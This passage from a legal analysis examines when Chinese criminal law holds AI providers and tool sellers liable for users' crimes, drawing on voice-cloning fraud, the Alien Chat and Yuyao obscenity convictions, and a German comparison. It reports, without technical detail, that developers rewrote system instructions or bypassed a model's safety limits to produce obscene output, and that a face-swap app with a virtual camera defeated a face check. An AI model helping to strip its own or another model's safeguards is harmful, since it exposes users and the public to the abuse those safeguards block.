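A notice that warns only that some users are fraudsters is harder to assess. A company that keeps operating after receiving it has literally "carried on", but its managers have learned nothing new. Convicting them on that basis would punish them for failing to investigate. It would be better to treat the notice as a reason to examine suspicious accounts, and to infer knowledge only from what the company then found or deliberately ignored.

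An ignored report of abuse counts as a sign of knowledge only if the company also neglected its legal management duties, so it matters which duties a supplier has. According to Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law-firm guide to Chinese AI regulation, the rules on "deep synthesis" have covered voice generation since January 2023 and apply both to firms that supply the underlying technology and to those that run the service. Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people must also file their algorithms with the authorities. But failing to file an algorithm does not show whether the company knew of a fraud, so courts should ask whether the neglected duty was related to the reported abuse.

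### Dedicated tools

Article 285(3) contains a separate and more heavily punished offense for supplying the means of breaking into computer systems or illegally controlling them. A supplier can commit it by providing a dedicated tool (a program made specially for that purpose), or by providing an ordinary program to someone they know is carrying out such an attack.

Deng read 83 judgments under this article alongside the 21 under Article 287-2. None of the main theories explained why the judgments differed, but Deng saw a clearer pattern after sorting the cases by how much of the principal's work the help did. The percentages in the table are Deng's analogy, not measurements.

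| Type of help | Share of the crime it completes | Matching offense | What the prosecution must prove | Judgments that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does most of the work, like a Trojan | 80% or more | Supplying a dedicated tool | The supplier knew what the tool could do | 71 of 74 |
| Does part of it, like software that keeps changing a user's IP address | 30–80% | Knowingly supplying a tool for an attack | The supplier knew of the principal's crime, and the principal used the tool for it | 6 of 9 |
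| Helps before or after, like hosting or payment | Under 30% | The assistance offense | The same, usually with a larger volume of help | 16 of 21 |

Deng drew the categories from the same judgments, so some of the close fit is to be expected. Still, the categories capture a real difference in what courts required. In 44 of the 83 tool judgments, there was no identified recipient or no record of contact with one. A court can apparently convict the seller of a Trojan without finding out who used it, because the program's purpose is clear from the program itself.

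Deng considers a tool dedicated if intrusion is its most prominent function, even if it has others. Under this test, a general-purpose language model that can write attack code on request is not a dedicated tool, while a model that someone has trained and packaged to break into company networks probably is. Courts have not always applied the term this carefully. They treated IP-switching software as a dedicated tool in three of seven cases. Another court convicted someone of supplying a dedicated tool because the software let users browse blocked foreign websites.

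The voice service doesn't fit Deng's typology well. The cloned voice deceives the parent, so it is part of the fraud rather than preparation for it. But the fraudster still has to choose the victims, make the calls and collect the money, so the service provides only partial help. Deng matches partial help with Article 285(3), which doesn't cover fraud. Deng acknowledged that the first two categories are wider than the existing offense and wanted the legislature to close the gap. Until it does, prosecutors would most likely use Article 287-2, because its text doesn't limit technical support to the periods before and after a crime.

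### Other kinds of supplier

A publisher of open weights has no user accounts to flag or cut off, so the usual signs of knowledge are mostly absent. It is harder to decide whether the publisher is responsible for what other people turn the model into. Deng would judge a program by what it can do when the supplier provides it, including anything possible with slight modification but excluding functions that someone else adds later. If a user can remove a model's safeguards by changing a setting, the publisher has arguably supplied the unrestricted model. If removing them takes new data and weeks of further training, responsibility should fall mainly on whoever did the training.

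A company that hosts a model and sells access through an interface keeps more control, but may know less about the final users. Suppose the voice company rents its model from such a host. The host's customer is a lawful business, and the fraudsters are customers of that business. Convicting the host would punish "help for help", which Xie criticized in the bank card cases. This changes if the host learns that its customer's whole product is a fraud tool.

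The maker of a face-swap app faces a different problem, because criminals use such apps to get past identity checks. *AI 换脸行为刑法规制的纠偏* (Liu Yanhong and Jiang Wenzhi, 2024) describes a 2020 case in which the defendant downloaded an ordinary face-swap app from Apple's App Store and combined it with virtual-camera software. The defendant used them to pass the face check on a traffic police app and put other drivers' penalty points on strangers' licenses. The court convicted the defendant of illegally intruding into a state computer system.

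Liu and Jiang think the court was wrong because the app accepted a false face but worked as designed, so nobody broke into it. If the court was right, a program made specially to defeat face checks could be a dedicated intrusion tool, and its maker could be guilty under Article 285(3) without knowing any of the users. If Liu and Jiang are right, prosecutors would have to rely on another offense, such as Article 287-2, and prove knowledge. The maker of the entertainment app should be safe under both views because defeating face checks is not the app's most prominent function.

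The easiest case to decide is a seller who advertises a voice cloner in fraudsters' chat groups as a way to imitate relatives. The advertisement shows what the seller expects buyers to do, and supplying a tool specially for crime is one of the listed grounds for inferring knowledge. The seller can't claim neutrality, even if the program is technically identical to the voice company's. If the seller also works with a particular fraud ring, prosecutors could charge the seller with fraud.

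### The same problem in German law

Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, asked when German law would punish a provider if a user makes child sexual abuse images with its model. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars analyzed a set of scenarios, and computer scientists compared their answers. After resolving its disagreements, the group concluded that providers can be accessories if they act with at least conditional intent, meaning they foresee and accept the crime.

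Later modification matters, as it does in Deng's approach. If a third party alters a model, liability shifts mainly to whoever changed it last. Safeguards also count heavily. State-of-the-art moderation can reduce the risk to a level criminal law tolerates, while weak or missing moderation suggests the provider accepted the risk. Liability for a downloadable model is assessed as of the download, but liability for a hosted model is assessed again with every request, so the host has to keep its safeguards current. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to prefer hosting, because a host can respond to misuse.

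More surprisingly, under their approach a clause in the terms of use forbidding abuse images does not protect the provider, and prosecutors may even use it to show that the provider foresaw and accepted the risk. In the Winny case, the Japanese Supreme Court instead counted the developer's warnings in his favor. That seems better, because a warning proves that the provider foresaw misuse but is weak evidence that the provider accepted it. Under the German court's own formula for neutral help, merely thinking a crime possible is usually not enough for liability either.

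For the voice company, the main difference is that Article 287-2 requires knowledge, while the German analysis starts from acceptance of a risk. Poor safeguards would therefore weaken its defense less in China, at least if courts actually require proof that it knew. However, a Chinese court can convict both the company and the responsible managers, while a company cannot itself commit a crime under German law.

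### Ignoring an order to fix the service

A provider that doesn't know of any particular crime may still commit the refusal offense in Article 286-1 if it ignores a regulator's order. The order must enforce an existing legal duty, and the refusal must lead to a serious result. The article names the mass spread of illegal information, harmful leaks of user data and the loss of criminal evidence. A parent's loss to a fraudster is none of these, so prosecutors would need the article's catch-all category.

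Prosecutors rarely use the refusal offense, and some scholars call it a "zombie clause", according to Cheng Yiqiao's *论信息网络安全管理义务的刑法评价及类型化展开* (2026). In one of Cheng's cases, a man surnamed Hu rented out programs for reaching blocked foreign websites to more than 2,000 users. The police summoned him twice in 2016, then penalized him and ordered him to stop. He continued for another two months, and a Shanghai court convicted him of the refusal offense. In the similar case in Deng's sample, the court convicted the supplier under Article 285(3), which requires no prior order. Whether a supplier has a right to be warned first can therefore depend on the charge.

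A regulator's order can also help prove the assistance offense. Regulators told the gaming platform Chenlong to stop users from advertising currency dealing in their profiles and from making disguised transfers of virtual coins. The platform knew that dealers were exchanging the coins for cash, and did not effectively stop them. The court found the platform's conduct met the requirements of both the refusal offense and Article 287-2, but convicted the platform's operators of running a casino, which carries a heavier penalty.

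Cheng worries that courts treat any failure to follow an order as a crime, and wants them to ask what kind of duty the provider breached. If technology only makes a familiar harm faster or easier to hide, the provider's duties should stay roughly what they were offline, but they become stricter if the provider's design changes how the harm happens. A provider that holds data the police need may have to cooperate even if its business did not cause the harm.

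Cheng's test is whether the same harm would still occur about as often, and in much the same way, without the platform's contribution. Swindlers pretended to be relatives on the phone long before voice cloning, which helps a voice-cloning company's case. But its case is weaker if cloned voices make the trick succeed ten times as often. Cheng wrote about platforms that organize their users' dealings, whereas the voice-cloning company does not connect fraudsters with victims. A duty to preserve recordings and answer police requests suits the company better than a general duty to prevent fraud.

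### Negligence, compliance and data crimes

Yuan Bin and Xue Liming (2024), in *生成式人工智能的刑法规制问题研究*, hold that none of Articles 285(3), 286-1 and 287-2 applies to providers of generative AI. This is largely right for a provider that is only generally aware of misuse, but it seems too broad as a rule. A voice company that keeps serving an account after the police have identified its owner as a fraudster, for example, has given technical support while knowing of a crime. A hosted AI service that defies a lawful order also seems to fall under the refusal offense in Article 286-1.

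Yuan and Xue would instead hold providers liable for negligence if they failed to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. Liu and Xu similarly propose a duty to foresee misuse, modeled on product liability. Under either proposal, providers could no longer escape liability by not looking for misuse, as they can under a knowledge test. But Chinese law punishes negligence only where a provision makes it a crime, and there is no crime of negligent fraud. The change would therefore require new legislation, which Yuan and Xue support. A company that failed to notice the three fraudsters is innocent today, but could be guilty under such a law if it should have noticed them.

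Yu Chong, in *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* (2019), would let a company reduce or avoid liability by running an effective compliance program, with risk assessments, independent compliance staff and procedures for uncovering offenses. The paper covers harm that AI systems themselves cause and expressly excludes crimes that people commit with AI as a tool, but the idea applies reasonably well to those crimes too. If the voice company reviews flagged accounts and closes those of proven fraudsters, its records are good evidence that it did not knowingly help them, though they would also show exactly when it learned of each one.

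Some officials want to turn this into formal guidance. Zhong Ruiyou, the chief procurator of Jinhua, Zhejiang, calls for compliance guidelines that set out each party's duties and the conditions for exemption in *让人工智能在法治轨道上向善而行* (2026). But he also wants clear rules for presuming fault, which could make the exemptions much less protective. If a court presumes that a provider is at fault whenever fraud occurs, the provider has to prove that its compliance program worked.

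*大模型刑事风险的数据犯罪规制模式* (2025) leaves accessory liability aside and treats the criminal risks of large models as risks of data processing. It recommends a new offense of illegally processing data. This approach suits voice cloning better than most uses of AI, because the service processes a recording of a person who may never have consented. It helps much less when a fraudster asks a language model for a persuasive letter, since there may be nothing wrong with the data.

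### The 2026 draft cybercrime law

New legislation could change these answers by giving AI providers more duties. The amended Cybersecurity Law has been in force since January 1, 2026, but that law's article on AI does little to add such duties. It commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening safety supervision, according to *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (Jin Xin, 2026).

A draft law on cybercrime could have more effect. The Ministry of Public Security released its 68 articles for comment on January 31, 2026, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* (2026). Caixin's *China Proposes New Law to Dismantle Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2026) says the draft mainly targets the SIM cards, bank accounts and internet infrastructure that criminal groups buy. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration opened consultation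 on Law on Prevention and Control of Cybercrime* (2026), it would also require providers in several sectors to monitor for false information and block it.

Whether this includes AI providers is less certain. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Public Security opened consultation on Law on Prevention and Control* (2026) lists AI development among the regulated activities, but that is the tracker's own classification and does not identify a specific duty. If the final law requires AI companies to monitor their users, it will also affect liability under Article 287-2, because a company that received a report of abuse and had neglected its monitoring would have failed to perform a legal management duty, and a court could infer knowledge from that failure.

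## How courts have treated AI developers

The two best-known Chinese convictions of AI developers both concern obscene material. In each case, the court treated the developers as principals, which left little room for the neutral assistance defense because it applies to helpers. The court took the same approach in Kuaibo, an older internet case.

### Kuaibo and the plea of neutral technology

Kuaibo made software for sharing and watching videos, which many people used for pornography. In 2016 a Beijing court convicted the company of spreading obscene material for profit, despite its argument that technology is neutral. The court held Kuaibo responsible for spreading the material itself, rather than for helping others spread it, although the company had not filmed any of it.

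Gao, writing about the case, distinguishes sharing, in which files pass between users, from caching. A company that stores a film and sends it out has done more than supply a video player. Gao also describes the provider's responsibility as secondary, justified mainly when the users are too numerous to identify, and says the punishment should be more limited than for those who act directly. That explains why the state wants to hold the provider responsible, but not why the provider's own conduct counts as spreading.

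AI developers find it harder than Kuaibo did to argue that their assistance is neutral, because their systems write the replies that users receive. Kuaibo's videos existed before anyone used its software.

### Alien Chat

Alien Chat was a companionship app in which members paid to talk with AI characters. It launched in May 2023 using a foreign company's language model. According to *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026), the app had more than 116,000 users, including 24,000 paying members, and had collected over 3.63 million yuan in fees by April 2024, when users reported it to the authorities. Police arrested two people who had developed and run it, and the service closed.

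In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both defendants of producing obscene material for profit under Article 363 of the Criminal Law. One received four years in prison and the other a year and a half.

The users had produced more than four million chat segments, too many to examine one by one. Examiners therefore took 12,495 segments from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classed 3,618 (29 percent) as obscene, Southern Metropolis Daily reported in *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026). The obscene segments came from 141 of the 150 users. The sample excluded free users, so the 29 percent may not hold for the app as a whole, but it is hard to argue that the obscene chats were a rare malfunction.

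The court relied heavily on the app's system instructions, the text that sets how a model should behave in every conversation. It found that the developers had repeatedly rewritten these instructions to overcome the model's ethical limits, and that the model would not otherwise have kept producing obscene text. The developers also promoted the app by ranking popular characters and rewarding the people who wrote them, according to the first-instance findings in Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026).

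Zhou Xiaoyang, a defense lawyer, said the developers' new instructions were meant to make the characters livelier and more emotionally responsive. Zhou also argued that foreign models of the time tended to produce sexual replies anyway. The second argument is stronger because, if the model would have written the same text without the instructions, they did not cause it.

The appeal dealt partly with that technical question. The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court heard the case on January 14, 2026, and adjourned to consider expert evidence. At a second hearing on May 21, an expert chosen by the court testified, mainly about whether the model had obvious defects. On December 3, the court changed the offense to producing *and disseminating* obscene material for profit and left both sentences unchanged. Press reports of the verdict do not give the court's reasons, so it is unclear how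 the judges assessed the expert's evidence.

The authorities had disagreed about the offense from the beginning. Beijing News (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判*, traces the charges against one defendant, whom it calls Wang:

| Stage | Offense |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain Wang | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating obscene material for profit; illegal use of information networks |
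| Police refer the case to prosecutors | Producing obscene material for profit; illegal use of information networks |
| Prosecutors indict | Disseminating obscene material for profit |
| Trial court convicts | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Appeal court convicts | Producing and disseminating obscene material for profit |

Article 287-2 does not appear at any stage of the case. The choice between the other offenses matters because producing depends on who created the text, while disseminating depends on whether it reached other people. In *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, Zhou told the South China Morning Post that the chats were one-on-one, that nobody shared them publicly, and that users had steered them toward sex. But Zhu Wei, a legal scholar whom Cao quotes, argues that such chats stop being private once an uncontrolled, profit-driven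 platform amplifies them.

The final verdict is easier to defend if "disseminating" includes sending obscene text to thousands of subscribers, even when each receives different text. But that reading would cover any paid AI service that returns obscene output, and only the mental element would separate a careless provider from a criminal one.

### Yuyao

The Yuyao court, in Zhejiang province, explained more fully why a developer counts as a maker. The main defendant, surnamed Zheng, had been a core AI programmer at a large Chinese game company. In July 2024 Zheng came across a foreign pornographic chatbot and decided to build something similar. The six-member team included a colleague and someone Zheng had met online.

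Six people bypassed the safety limits of an existing model, added a function for obscene images, and opened the service on a foreign platform in January 2025. Users paid, chose a character, generated a sexual conversation, and could then spend points on pictures. Police began investigating in July 2025 and had caught all six by September.

The service had generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones but earned only $24,000, or about 170,000 yuan, according to Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). Examiners checked a random sample of 12,500 stills and all of the animated images, and classed more than 9,000 of those stills and more than 5,000 of the animated images as obscene. If the sample's rate of at least 72 percent held for all the stills, more than 266,000 of them would be obscene.

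The court convicted all six of producing obscene material for profit and found the circumstances serious. It imposed fines and prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. Nobody appealed, and the judgment is in force. Even the shortest term is longer than the maximum under Article 287-2.

The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users could act only within a technical framework the defendants had built in advance. It held that the defendants were the makers of the obscene content because they had "substantial control" (实质性控制) over the model's output and their conduct was a direct cause of that content.

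Zhu Zhanglin, the judge who handled the case, told Legal Daily that producing obscene material means expressing ideas or feelings in it through conception, design or arrangement. This definition could cover a person who designs the system without composing any particular picture. Zhu said the defendants had turned a general tool into one specialized for crime, and that "technological neutrality" could not excuse them.

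Alien Chat earned about twenty times as much as the Yuyao service, yet the longest sentence in its case was only two months longer. Income clearly does not decide these sentences, and image counts are an awkward substitute because one user can generate hundreds of pictures in an evening. Judge Zhu accepts this and would give less weight to totals that the technology inflates. The judge would also distinguish mass generation from generation on request, and public distribution from closed chats.

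### If the users commit no crime

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected to the first Alien Chat verdict. Yan told Beijing News, in comments the South China Morning Post also reported, that developers only provide a tool and at most help users generate pornographic content. Yan considered it questionable to punish developers for helping if the authorities don't charge the users.

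This is a strong objection to a charge of helping. Article 363 punishes producing or disseminating obscene material for profit, and someone who pays to read a sexual story alone does neither for profit. If the users committed no crime, the developers have no principal to assist. The exception in the 2019 interpretation would not support the charge either, because it covers conduct that the authorities cannot verify. In Alien Chat, the authorities had the chat records, which showed users doing something that is not a crime.

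The objection fails against a charge of making, because that charge concerns the developer's own act. The developer also has the profit motive that the user lacks. If an illustrator draws obscene pictures to order, a court can convict the illustrator without asking whether the customers committed a crime.

Yan could reply that the illustrator comparison assumes the developer is the author of the machine's output. An illustrator reads the request and decides every line, while a developer may never see the conversation and is more like a typewriter maker, who doesn't write the novels typed on it. This version of the objection is about who counts as the author, so the users' innocence is irrelevant.

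The Yuyao court answered that the defendants had substantial control, which is a good answer on those facts. A typewriter is equally useful for any text, but the defendants had set up their system to produce an obscene picture in a few clicks. The result also fits the pattern Deng found in hacking-tool cases, where courts often convicted even though no user had been identified.

The same argument would not work for every crime that involves AI. Obscenity law punishes making certain content for profit, whatever happens to it afterwards, while fraud law punishes deceiving someone out of money, and a cloned voice is only a means of doing that. A voice-cloning company may therefore have substantial control over every recording it generates without committing fraud. Prosecutors would have to return to the law on helpers, where neutral assistance matters again.

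### Would control also reach a careful provider?

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot that handles a million conversations a day. Its filters stop nearly all sexual requests, but 200 obscene replies get through. The company wrote the system instructions, can change the filters at any time, and confines users to an interface it designed. In these respects it has as much control as the Yuyao defendants had. If control were enough to make a company the maker of its chatbot's replies, this company would be the maker of those 200.

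The court's conclusion was narrower than its reasoning about control, applying to providers that use technical means to bypass a model's ethical and safety limits. Judge Zhu added that generative models usually have built-in filters and are not themselves tools of crime. The Alien Chat trial court similarly stressed the changes the developers had made. Neither decision supports convicting a company solely because its safeguards sometimes fail.

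A company that keeps repairing its filters also lacks the intent required for the crime of producing obscene material for profit. Chinese law treats a person as acting intentionally if they want a harmful result or foresee it and accept it, and such a company is trying to prevent that result.

It is harder to say what should happen to a company that merely benefits from a weakness in its safeguards. Suppose its managers learn that a third of its subscription income comes from obscene role-play that the filter misses because of a known fault, and they decide not to fix the fault. They haven't broken through any safeguard, so the Yuyao rule doesn't literally apply. But they control the output, know what it is, and have chosen to keep the money. A prosecutor would have a serious case, and the Kuaibo decision would support it, since Kuaibo was convicted of spreading material it had not created.

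An app built on a model that never had effective safeguards raises a similar problem. Zhou made a similar argument about foreign models, but the trial court found that the rewritten instructions were decisive. A developer that changed nothing could contest causation more successfully, but it would still have to explain why it kept selling the service after learning what the service produced.

The defendants in both cases had built applications on existing models, and the suppliers of those models were not among them. Reasoning based on control favors some of these suppliers. A publisher of open weights, for example, controls neither the instructions nor the images that someone else's application generates. Under the Yuyao reasoning, the maker is most naturally whoever builds and runs that application.

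### A content producer's responsibility

Regulators had already treated AI providers as more than carriers of other people's content. Article 9 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI gives them the "responsibilities of network information content producers", in the translation ComplexDiscovery quotes in *When AI Becomes Accomplice*, and the corresponding security obligations. In Wang Huawei's four classes of network provider, this would put them closest to the content class, which has no special protection.

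Article 9 should not be applied to criminal law without limit, because the measures are administrative rules and in China only national legislation can create a crime. Applied that way, it would settle Yan's objection by making the provider the producer of everything its model wrote. A provider may have to remove an obscene reply as though it had published the text itself, even if it did not intentionally make the text for profit.

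The measures can still matter as evidence. According to Cao, the Alien Chat trial court found that both defendants knew of them but had not carried out the required security assessment, filed with the cybersecurity authorities, or checked whether the output was lawful. Zhou objected that the app was already running when the measures came out in July 2023 and that a start-up needs time to adapt. This objection has some force for the first few weeks, but much less for April 2024, when the app was still operating without these controls.

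The failure to check output is more relevant than the missing assessment and filing because it relates to the harm charged. In Alien Chat, both mattered less than the finding that the developers had deliberately changed the model's behavior.

### The Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion

In civil disputes, the Supreme People's Court has been more cautious about holding AI providers responsible. Its opinion on disputes involving AI, which took effect on September 7, 2026, has 24 provisions and guides courts in applying existing law. Sarah Zhao, a lawyer, explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion is neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation.

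Under the opinion, a provider is normally liable for harm only if it was at fault, unless another law sets a stricter rule. Under Article 7, courts should be careful before holding generative AI providers liable. A provider may be liable if it doesn't act promptly after someone properly notifies it that its service is generating content that violates their personality rights, such as those over their name or likeness.

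The drafters reasoned that generative AI disputes resemble older disputes about online platforms, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). They therefore borrowed the "safe harbor" rule, which requires a platform to act after a valid notice. Chinese courts have ruled both for and against AI providers in civil cases. They found the provider not liable in the country's first case over harm from an AI "hallucination" (a false statement that a model invents), but liable in another case where the model had made up criminal accusations.

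The court's adjudication committee did not want providers to ignore obvious violations. It said courts could still apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes a provider jointly liable if it knew *or should have known* that a user was violating someone's rights and failed to take necessary measures. "Should have known" is a lower standard than the knowledge Article 287-2 requires.

The opinion covers criminal law only briefly. The drafters added Article 20 after the committee asked for a clearer statement on crimes committed with AI. One of the article's examples is a driver who turns on assisted driving, uses an unauthorized device to defeat the driver-monitoring system, and causes an accident. According to a Beijing Youth Daily commentary, *“越狱”AI大模型造黄，研发人员获刑冤不冤？* (2026), the opinion also calls for strict punishment of people who use deepfakes to make, sell or spread obscene material.

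These provisions mainly cover people who use AI to commit crimes, and they do not define when a supplier becomes an accessory. Under the opinion, courts should also treat innovative conduct in AI research and application with care, and respect the rule that only the law can define a crime. A developer with working safeguards could cite that passage in its defense, but the Yuyao defendants would have struggled to present their changes as innovation.

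The same company can resemble a platform in a civil case and the maker of the output in a criminal one. These positions are compatible if the criminal cases depend on deliberate changes to the model. They would conflict if courts treated a provider as the maker merely because it controlled the model, since it could then go to prison for output for which it would not owe damages.

### Sellers of tools

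Alien Chat and Yuyao give little guidance on suppliers whose customers are themselves criminals. In April 2026, the Ministry of Public Security announced that police in Jinhua, Zhejiang, had detained eight suspects over pornographic content made with AI. Cao's *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (2026) reports that accounts in an online group had offered obscene images as "customized services". If the suspects sold such images for profit, they could be principals under Article 363. Anyone who knowingly supplied their software could then be charged with helping them, and Yan's objection would no longer apply.

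Some people who sold AI tools and tutorials for making pornography have been convicted in China, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* (2026). The summary does not name the offense, so the case cannot be used as an example of how courts apply Article 287-2. Tutorials written for that purpose are also unlikely to count as neutral assistance, as is a voice cloner advertised to fraudsters.

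A case against someone who sold face-swapping, voice-cloning or automated-calling software to fraudsters would be a better test of Article 287-2. The customers' crime would be fraud, and the software could also have honest uses. The court could not treat the seller as the maker of obscene content, so it would have to decide what the seller knew about the fraud and whether the sale was still ordinary business.
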